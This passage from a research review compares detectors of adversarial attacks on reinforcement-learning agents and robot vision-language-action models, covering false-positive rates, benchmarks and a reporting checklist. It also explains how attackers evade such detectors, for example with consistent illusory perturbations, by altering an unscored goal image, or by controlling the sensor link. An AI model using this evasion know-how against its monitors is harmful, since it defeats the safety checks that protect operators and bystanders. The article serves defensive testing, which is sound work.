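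Bhosikar and colleagues tested the alarm on 498 clips, with a false block position 17 pixels from the true one:

| What the attacker alters | Budget | Rise in surprise | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2/255 | 23 times | 1.00 | 100% |
| One frame | 8/255 | 116 times | 1.00 | 100% |
| Every frame | 2/255 | 3.4 times | 0.84 | 44% |
| Every frame | 4/255 | 5.4 times | 0.89 | 57% |
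| Every frame | 8/255 | 5.6 times | 0.91 | 59% |

Across all tests of consistent alteration, the alarm caught 42–59% of clips. A single altered frame makes the block seem to jump 17 pixels and back, which the model doesn't predict. If every frame shows the same displacement, the block appears to move almost as predicted. The remaining mismatch may come from optimising each frame separately, which leaves the false position slightly unsteady. An attacker who smoothed out this unsteadiness might be harder to catch.

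A 5% FPR is more lenient than most detector studies allow. If the scores are normally distributed, which fits the AUCs and TPRs in the table fairly well, the TPR at 1% FPR would be only about 18% at the smallest budget and 33% at the largest.

The information limit can also be used to calculate a minimum divergence from a detector's results. A TPR of 42–59% at 5% FPR requires a divergence of at least 0.36–0.67 nats, so these attacks are far from perfect illusions. The true divergence may be much higher, and a better detector might catch many more of the clips.

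The attacker can also avoid triggering the alarm by altering the goal image, because the model never predicts that image and so computes no surprise for it. This attack reduced the agent's success rate to 32%. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera frame. More generally, a tester should list every input that affects the agent's actions and check that the detector scores each one.

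### What breaks the illusion

The limit applies to a detector when the attacker controls all of its inputs. Adding information that the attacker can't alter may raise the divergence and can never lower it.

SHIFT-I's false history drifts away from the real one, so a single accurate frame can expose the attack by showing the car on the wrong side of the crossing. The attacker can't simply pause, so SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames between its harmful ones. It does this even when the study gives its attack rate as 25%, so the results at that setting don't show what an attacker could do by altering only a quarter of the observations. SHIFT-O does let true frames through, but it makes objects suddenly appear or vanish, which a good model of the scene could detect.

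The SHIFT study describes this as a trade-off among three properties of an attack: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the history the agent has seen, and staying close to the true frame. Small pixel perturbations have the last two but don't change the scene's meaning, since the cars and pedestrians stay where they are. No attack in the study has all three properties, and it is not known whether one could.

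A second sensor that the attacker can't tamper with can make an otherwise undetectable attack easy to detect, even if the sensor is only moderately accurate. In the single-decision game, suppose such a sensor reports the true state correctly 90% of the time. Without an attack, it disagrees with the agent's observation in 10% of games. Under the perfect illusory attack, it disagrees in 63%, and the divergence rises from zero to 0.83 nats per game. An alarm triggered by five or more disagreements in ten games would have an FPR of 0.2% and a TPR of 88%.

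A trusted reward signal can also reveal such an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no access to its true reward while it operates. With access to it, a robot whose falsified observations show it running forwards could detect the mismatch, because it would be receiving no reward.

This kind of defence seems practical for many robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies policies with a hidden trigger, and treats as normal for real robots an attacker who can change the camera's view but not the other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues also conclude that an attacker may have to compromise sensors besides the camera to stay hidden. However, the second sensor must measure something the attacker is falsifying. If the attacker changes where a pedestrian appears to be, for example, a thermometer won't reveal it. An attacker who controls the network link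 that carries all the readings can also make them agree.

### What consistency costs the attacker

Limiting the divergence usually means doing less harm. In the four simulated tasks, the $\epsilon$-illusory attack did between 66% and nearly 100% of the ordinary attack's damage, measured by the fall in return. The perfect attack did between 16% (in Hopper) and 96% (in CartPole). An attacker who expects an alarm to stop the agent is often better off accepting less damage, because the detector caught the ordinary attack almost every time.

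*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem for attacks that change the agent's actions instead of its observations. The attacker can fix the divergence and maximise the damage, or fix the damage and find the attack that is hardest to detect. A tester could use the second version to find how much harm an attack can do before a given detector starts to flag it.

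Consistent attacks also require much more knowledge and computation than FGSM:

- Illusory attacks need an accurate simulator of the environment. Training the $\epsilon$-illusory attacker took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for the ordinary one.
- SHIFT needs the true state at every step, the agent's Q-values and a separate diffusion model for each environment. It takes about 0.2 seconds per frame, ten times as long as PGD. The study calls this fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent at full speed makes three decisions in that time.
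- The attack on LeWorldModel needs the encoder's weights and a picture of the false scene. The standard search takes 0.46 seconds per frame on one graphics processor. A shorter search takes 0.10 seconds and fools the encoder almost as often. The goal image needs altering only once, before the agent starts.

Khazraei and colleagues show that an attacker who can estimate the machine's true state almost exactly can remain hidden with probability arbitrarily close to one. Without such an estimate, the probability depends on how well the machine normally behaves and how far the attacker wants to push it. A controller that quickly corrects errors makes hiding easier, probably because the false readings soon settle into a normal pattern. Machines that quickly become unstable without correct control are most at risk, because a short deception is enough to do serious harm.

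## Comparing detectors across published studies

In Pong, AD³ detected every attacked game, SO-INRD caught 85% of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, and EPS-AD flagged 45% of AAT's. These results can't be ranked because the first is a share of whole games, the second is a share of single observations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the third was reported without a false-positive rate.

### What each study measured

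The table lists the main protocols. (A2C is a training algorithm closely related to A3C.)

| Study | Tasks and agents | Attacks and budget | One verdict per | Positives | Threshold | Metric | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Five Atari games; DQN | FGSM, iterative FGSM, Carlini and Wagner; 0.003 per value | Observation | Perturbations that change the action | All thresholds | Precision-recall curve | No |
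| Tekgul and Marchal | Three Atari games; DQN, A2C, PPO | FGSM and four reusable perturbations; 0.01 per value | Episode | Attacked episodes | Percentile of clean scores, chosen for the best F1 | Precision and recall | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Five simulated robots; TD3, PPO | Four attacks; 0.075 to 0.15 | Observation | Perturbed observations | Few misses, then the best F1 | F1, miss rate, accuracy on clean runs | Yes, scored by return |
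| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Four simulated control tasks | Learned and simulator-based attacks; limit on divergence | Episode | Attacked episodes | About 3% of clean episodes flagged | Share of episodes flagged | Partly: attack limit fitted to the detector |
| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Seven Atari games; double DQN | Six attacks; sizes missing from the main text | Observation | Perturbed observations | 1% FPR | TPR | Yes, keeping 90% of the impact |
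| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | Three Atari games | Nine attacks; limit on Euclidean length | Observation | Perturbed observations | Not stated | Share flagged | No |
| Mittag and colleagues | Moon lander; DQN | Nine faults, no attacks | Time step | Steps after the fault begins | Differs between detectors | AUC, FPR at 95% TPR, delay | No |

No two rows use the same combination of decision unit, positives, threshold and metric. Other studies add further variants. Bhosikar and colleagues report the TPR at 5% FPR for their world-model alarm, and Pintor and colleagues ran their driving detector at 10% FPR.

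Perturbation budgets also differ, even between attacks with the same name. Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM could change each value in a Pong frame by more than three times as much as Lin and colleagues' could.

### Which figures convert

Some of these metrics contain enough information to recover an FPR. If $q$ is the share of positives among the scored cases, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

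Lin and colleagues attacked half of all steps, so $q$ would be 0.5 if every perturbation counted as a positive. If one of their curves passed through a recall (TPR) of 90% and a precision of 95%, the FPR at that point would then be $0.9\times0.05/0.95\approx4.7\%$.

But the tester counted only the perturbations that changed the agent's action as positives. If 60% of the 500 perturbations did so, 1,000 steps contain 300 positives, 200 failed attacks and 500 clean steps. A recall of 90% then gives 270 correct flags, and a precision of 95% means about 14 false ones. The FPR is 14 out of 500, or 2.8%, if the tester left out the failed attacks, and 14 out of 700, or 2.0%, if they counted as negatives. It would be 4.7% if every perturbation counted as a positive. The same recall and precision can therefore correspond to any of these three rates, and a reader needs to know the attack's success rate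 and how failed attacks were counted to work out the FPR.

A reader also can't reliably get TPR at 1% FPR from a printed precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and a recall of 90%, an FPR of 1% gives a precision of 98.9% and an FPR of 2% gives 97.8%, a difference of about a hundredth of the graph's height.

The conversion can also reveal inconsistencies in a published table. For AD³ on a DQN agent in Breakout, Tekgul and Marchal report a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.0 for four attacks. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked games, these figures imply an FPR of about 43%. For the fifth attack, precision and recall are both 0.2, which implies an FPR of 80% under the same assumption. A detector with a fixed threshold has only one FPR on a given set of clean games, so either the clean games differed between attacks or the ratio of clean to attacked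 games varied.

Xiong and colleagues give an F1 score and a miss rate, which together determine the precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{F_1\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR}-F_1}.$$

For the PPO agent on Hopper under the opposite attack, an F1 of 0.82 with almost no misses gives a precision of 69%. The attack rate is unknown because the attacker alters observations only when the agent looks vulnerable. On clean runs, the FPR was at most 5%. If it was the same during the attack, a precision of 69% means the attacker altered no more than about 10% of observations. If the attacker altered more, the detector flagged clean observations more often during the attack than in a clean run. This is plausible because the detector has a memory, so recent perturbed observations could distort its reconstruction of the next clean ones.

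The false-positive rate (FPR) is one minus the accuracy on clean runs. Converting an AUC to a detection rate at a fixed FPR requires an assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

A detector's TPR at 5% FPR limits its TPR at 1% FPR. It can't be higher at 1%, because a stricter threshold never catches more. It also doesn't have to fall below a fifth of the original value, because the operator could keep the looser threshold and ignore four out of five alarms at random. Bhosikar and colleagues' best TPR on consistently altered frames was 59% at 5% FPR, so their alarm could reach between 12% and 59% at 1% FPR. The bell-curve estimate of 33% is within that range, but the range is too wide for a useful comparison.

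The percentages for EPS-AD and Layer Regression can't be ranked because they come without an FPR, which can't be calculated from a detection rate alone. A defended agent's return can't be converted to a detection rate at a fixed FPR either, because it depends on how well the agent acts after an alarm as well as on how often the alarm is right.

### Differences that remain when the metric agrees

#### Target and achieved false-positive rates

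Two detectors set to the same target FPR can have different actual FPRs. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a detector on OpenVLA and π0, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The threshold keeps the FPR below 5% on clean images with patches of random noise added, and choosing it requires no attack data. On clean observations without these patches, the FPR ranged from 0% to 3.0% across the two models and four groups of tasks.

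The average TPR was 97.8% for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, but OpenVLA also had a higher average FPR, at 1.7% against 0.9%. If the scores were normally distributed, setting both FPRs to 1% would give TPRs of roughly 96.5% and 94.1%. About 40% of the TPR gap would then come from the difference in thresholds. This correction is possible only because the study reports both rates.

#### Baselines from image classification

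Most of the rival detectors in these studies come from image classification, and the studies often keep their original settings. Lin and colleagues ran feature squeezing with the default parameters its inventors suggest for images, including a 2×2 median filter. A filter that suits photographs might blur a ball only a few pixels wide and change the policy's output on clean frames. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports that a DQN agent scored 18.2 in Pong with a median filter and 19.8 without one, so the damage may be small in practice. Even so, trying a few filter sizes on clean frames would have taken little effort.

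Their dropout baseline has a different flaw. It needs a policy trained with dropout, so they trained a separate DQN agent for it. The detector therefore protected a different policy with its own weak points, and a white-box attacker would compute different perturbations against that policy. They treated the autoencoder more fairly by building it to match the frame predictor.

OAO is the only outside baseline in Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's 2023 comparison. Its results depend on the amount of noise and the thresholds for pairs of actions, but the main text doesn't explain how Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen chose either. OAO's 3.6% on Carlini and Wagner's attack may be close to the best it can do on Atari agents, since feature matching breaks it anyway, but the published comparison can't establish that.

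#### Settings chosen on the test attacks

Tekgul and Marchal chose AD³'s settings by F1 score for each of nine combinations of game and training algorithm. The selected threshold ranged from the 90th percentile of clean scores to the maximum, and the share of the window that had to exceed it ranged from 60% to 100%. They measured the reported precision and recall on the same five attacks they used to choose the settings.

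Picking the best of many settings on a small test inflates the result. Suppose a tester tries 20 settings on 20 episodes, and each setting has a true error rate of 10% per episode. Any one setting has a 12% chance of a perfect score. If the settings' results were independent, the chance that at least one looked perfect would be 93%. Settings of one detector usually make similar mistakes, so the inflation is smaller but doesn't disappear.

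Researchers should choose detector settings on one set of episodes and attacks and report results on another. They should also give every detector in the comparison a similar amount of tuning. Tekgul and Marchal did at least tune the threshold for their version of visual foresight.

#### Agents of different skill

A detector's score depends on the policy it monitors. A half-trained DQN may have nearly equal Q-values for several actions, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change its choice, and its play may be more erratic even without an attack. Lin and colleagues used only agents that reached at least 80% of the maximum reward in the last ten training iterations, and they trained three agents per game from different initial weights. The quality of the agents is harder to judge in most of the other studies.

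*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports a clean Qbert score of 22,841 for its TRPO agent and 2,459 for its PPO agent. Either the PPO agent is much weaker or the table has a misprint. More seriously, the same table gives average scores for four agents under nine attacks, and each of the 36 averages is the same to two decimal places whether or not the attack had access to the policy's weights. Only the margins of error differ. This is almost certainly a copying error, so readers can't tell from the table how much harm the attacks did without that access in Qbert, one of the three games used for the detection test.

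#### The choice of games

Pong is the only game that all four Atari studies in the table share. Researchers choose the other games they test, and their choice can change which detector scores higher. On FGSM, FO-INRD's average TPR over Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's seven games is 77%, against 62% for OAO. Over just Alien, Pong and Robotank, the averages are 61% for FO-INRD and 74% for OAO. OAO has the higher average in seven of the 35 possible sets of three games.

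There is no evidence that any of these researchers picked games to favour a detector. But a reader can't rule it out when a study doesn't explain its choice of games, or when a game in one table is missing from another, as Pong is from Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's feature-matching results. Researchers would remove this doubt by naming the games before running the detectors.

### Was the 2023 detector the first?

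Lin and colleagues published a detector for adversarial manipulations in deep reinforcement learning in 2017, so Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen are wrong to call their 2023 method "the first method to investigate detection of adversarial manipulations in deep reinforcement learning". Both studies used Pong and Seaquest, and both tested FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack. AD³ and Xiong and colleagues' detector also came before the 2023 study.

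The 2023 paper does not cite the 2017 paper about detection, although it cites another 2017 paper with the same first author about when to attack an agent. It is plausible that SO-INRD was the first detector for agents to use the curvature of the policy's loss, a narrower claim that the 2023 paper makes elsewhere.

The mistake about priority matters mainly because it left the experiments without a detector built for agents as a comparison. SO-INRD beat OAO and a simpler version of itself, but nobody has shown that it beats visual foresight. The two would be easy to compare, because both score every observation and a tester could set both to a 1% FPR on the same clean runs.

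The result is hard to predict. Visual foresight uses earlier frames, which SO-INRD does not, but its score hardly rises when an attack only just changes the preferred action. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 on the predicted frame, and an attacker swaps them, the score is only 0.08. An ordinary prediction error could produce a score that high, so visual foresight might also be poor at detecting Carlini and Wagner's method at zero confidence.

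That comparison should also include how much setup each detector needs. Visual foresight needs a trained frame predictor for each game, while SO-INRD needs only a calibration run, so most people would choose SO-INRD if the two detected equally well.

### A fair comparison of two detectors

1. Train several agents for each game from different random seeds, report their clean returns, and freeze them.
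2. Record clean episodes for each agent, and give both detectors the same ones for training, calibration and testing.
3. Run each attack on the live agent with neither detector responding. Store every perturbed observation, the clean one it replaced, and the observations and actions that came before. Both detectors then score the same recordings.
4. Set both thresholds on the calibration episodes and measure the achieved FPR on the test episodes.
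5. Compare the TPRs at the same achieved FPR, with an interval for the difference.

The detectors must not respond in step 3, because stopping the agent or repairing an observation would change the rest of the episode, and the two detectors would then face different attacks. A tester can measure the benefit of a response in a separate experiment.

Comparing detectors at the same achieved FPR can reverse their ranking. Suppose both detectors' thresholds are set for a 1% FPR. Detector A catches 92% of perturbed observations and flags 1.6% of clean test observations, while detector B catches 90% and flags 0.7%. With bell-shaped scores, A would catch about 89% at exactly 1% FPR and B about 92%. The tester can avoid assuming bell-shaped scores by moving each threshold until the detector flags 1% of the clean test observations. The original thresholds are still worth reporting because an operator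 has to set one in advance.

The bootstrap over episodes can also give an interval for the difference in TPR between two detectors. In each round, the tester draws agents, then episodes from each agent, and uses the same draw for both detectors. The tester then resets each detector's threshold to give 1% FPR on the drawn clean episodes and subtracts one TPR from the other. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. This interval is crude with only three or four agents, so the tester should also report the difference for each agent.

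Testing detectors on the same episodes matters because some episodes are hard for every detector. Suppose two detectors have average TPRs of 92% and 90% over 20 attacked episodes from one agent, and each detector's TPR varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives an interval for the difference of about −4 to +8 points. If the detectors' results have a correlation of 0.95, the paired interval is about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The detectors' separate intervals overlap heavily in both cases, so overlapping error bars in a published table don't show that two detectors are equally good.

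This comparison doesn't work directly for a detector that judges whole episodes, such as AD³. The tester can instead make the other detector judge whole episodes too, for example by taking its highest score in each one, and then set both detectors to flag the same share of clean episodes.

### Shared benchmarks and replications

As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test detectors for reinforcement-learning agents against computed attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Existing benchmarks each cover part of this task.

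The closest study is the fault benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, published in July 2026 with its code, trained policy and full results. Its main limitation is that all results come from one policy in one environment, a moon lander with eight sensor values.

Users can add faults and detectors to the framework, so someone could add FGSM, but it would have to run live, as four of the nine faults do. The other five alter a recording after the episode ends. If FGSM were added that way, the recording would pair perturbed observations with actions the agent chose from the original ones. SO-INRD would take more work to add because it needs the policy's weights as well as the record of an episode, and the framework gives detectors only the record. Visual foresight would need images and far more data than the benchmark's 30 clean runs of at most 500 steps.

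Two earlier benchmarks also leave out attackers. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of simple environments and corrupted the images in visual ones, then compared three ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. Ensembles, which measure how much several networks disagree, did best. Existing detectors failed the persistent-noise tests of Nasvytis and colleagues even without an attacker choosing the worst disturbance.

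Two benchmarks from 2026 include attacks but don't score any detectors. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents related to Dreamer on 20 robot and control tasks. Some of their attacks target the policy's choice of action, and others target its estimate of future reward or the world model's internal state. Attacks on these other targets could do as much damage as attacks on the choice of action. The benchmark measures the return and tries defences such as smoothing the image. All the attacks in Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's test target the choice of action, and SO-INRD uses the loss for that choice, so testing it against attacks on the other targets would be informative.

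In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for a strong attack. Their program tries different attack methods, budgets and numbers of steps on 46 Atari and control tasks, using the results to choose what to try next. It achieved roughly twice the normalised score loss of its baselines. They warn that weak, hand-tuned attacks make agents look more robust than they are, and the same is true of detectors. The program rates an attack by the damage it does and how erratic it makes the agent's actions, with deductions for running time and inconsistent results. Adding a penalty for each alarm the detector raises would turn the program into an automated adaptive test.

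Independent replication is even rarer. Tekgul and Marchal's test of visual foresight is only a partial replication, because they measured the agent's return, not the true-positive rate. Surveys such as Wu and colleagues' summarise published work without rerunning the detectors. No outside group appears to have published a replication of SO-INRD or AD³, so the results for each come from one team's code and agents.

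### A reporting checklist

A study that reports the following would let readers compare its results with others and repeat the test:

- **Agents:** training algorithm, number of separately trained agents, clean return of each, and saved weights.
- **Environment:** version, preprocessing, frame stacking, random seeds, and the reason for choosing these games or tasks.
- **Attacks:** method, budget or the perturbation lengths reached, number of steps, confidence, attack rate, and what the attacker knows.
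- **Harm:** share of actions changed, and the undefended agent's return under each attack.
- **Cases:** what receives a verdict, which perturbations count as positives, what happens to failed ones, and where the clean cases come from.
- **Threshold:** the data and rule that set it, the target FPR, and the FPR achieved on new clean episodes.
- **Tuning:** how many settings the researchers tried for each detector, including the baselines, and on which attacks.
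- **Results:** TPR at 1% FPR for every attack and game, the full ROC curve, and the delay before an alarm.
- **Uncertainty:** number of clean and attacked episodes, and intervals from resampling whole episodes, including one for the difference between detectors.
- **Adaptive attack:** its objective, the search effort, and the share of attempts that change the action without an alarm.
- **Raw scores:** the detection score of every test case, with its episode and time step, so that others can compute any metric the study left out.
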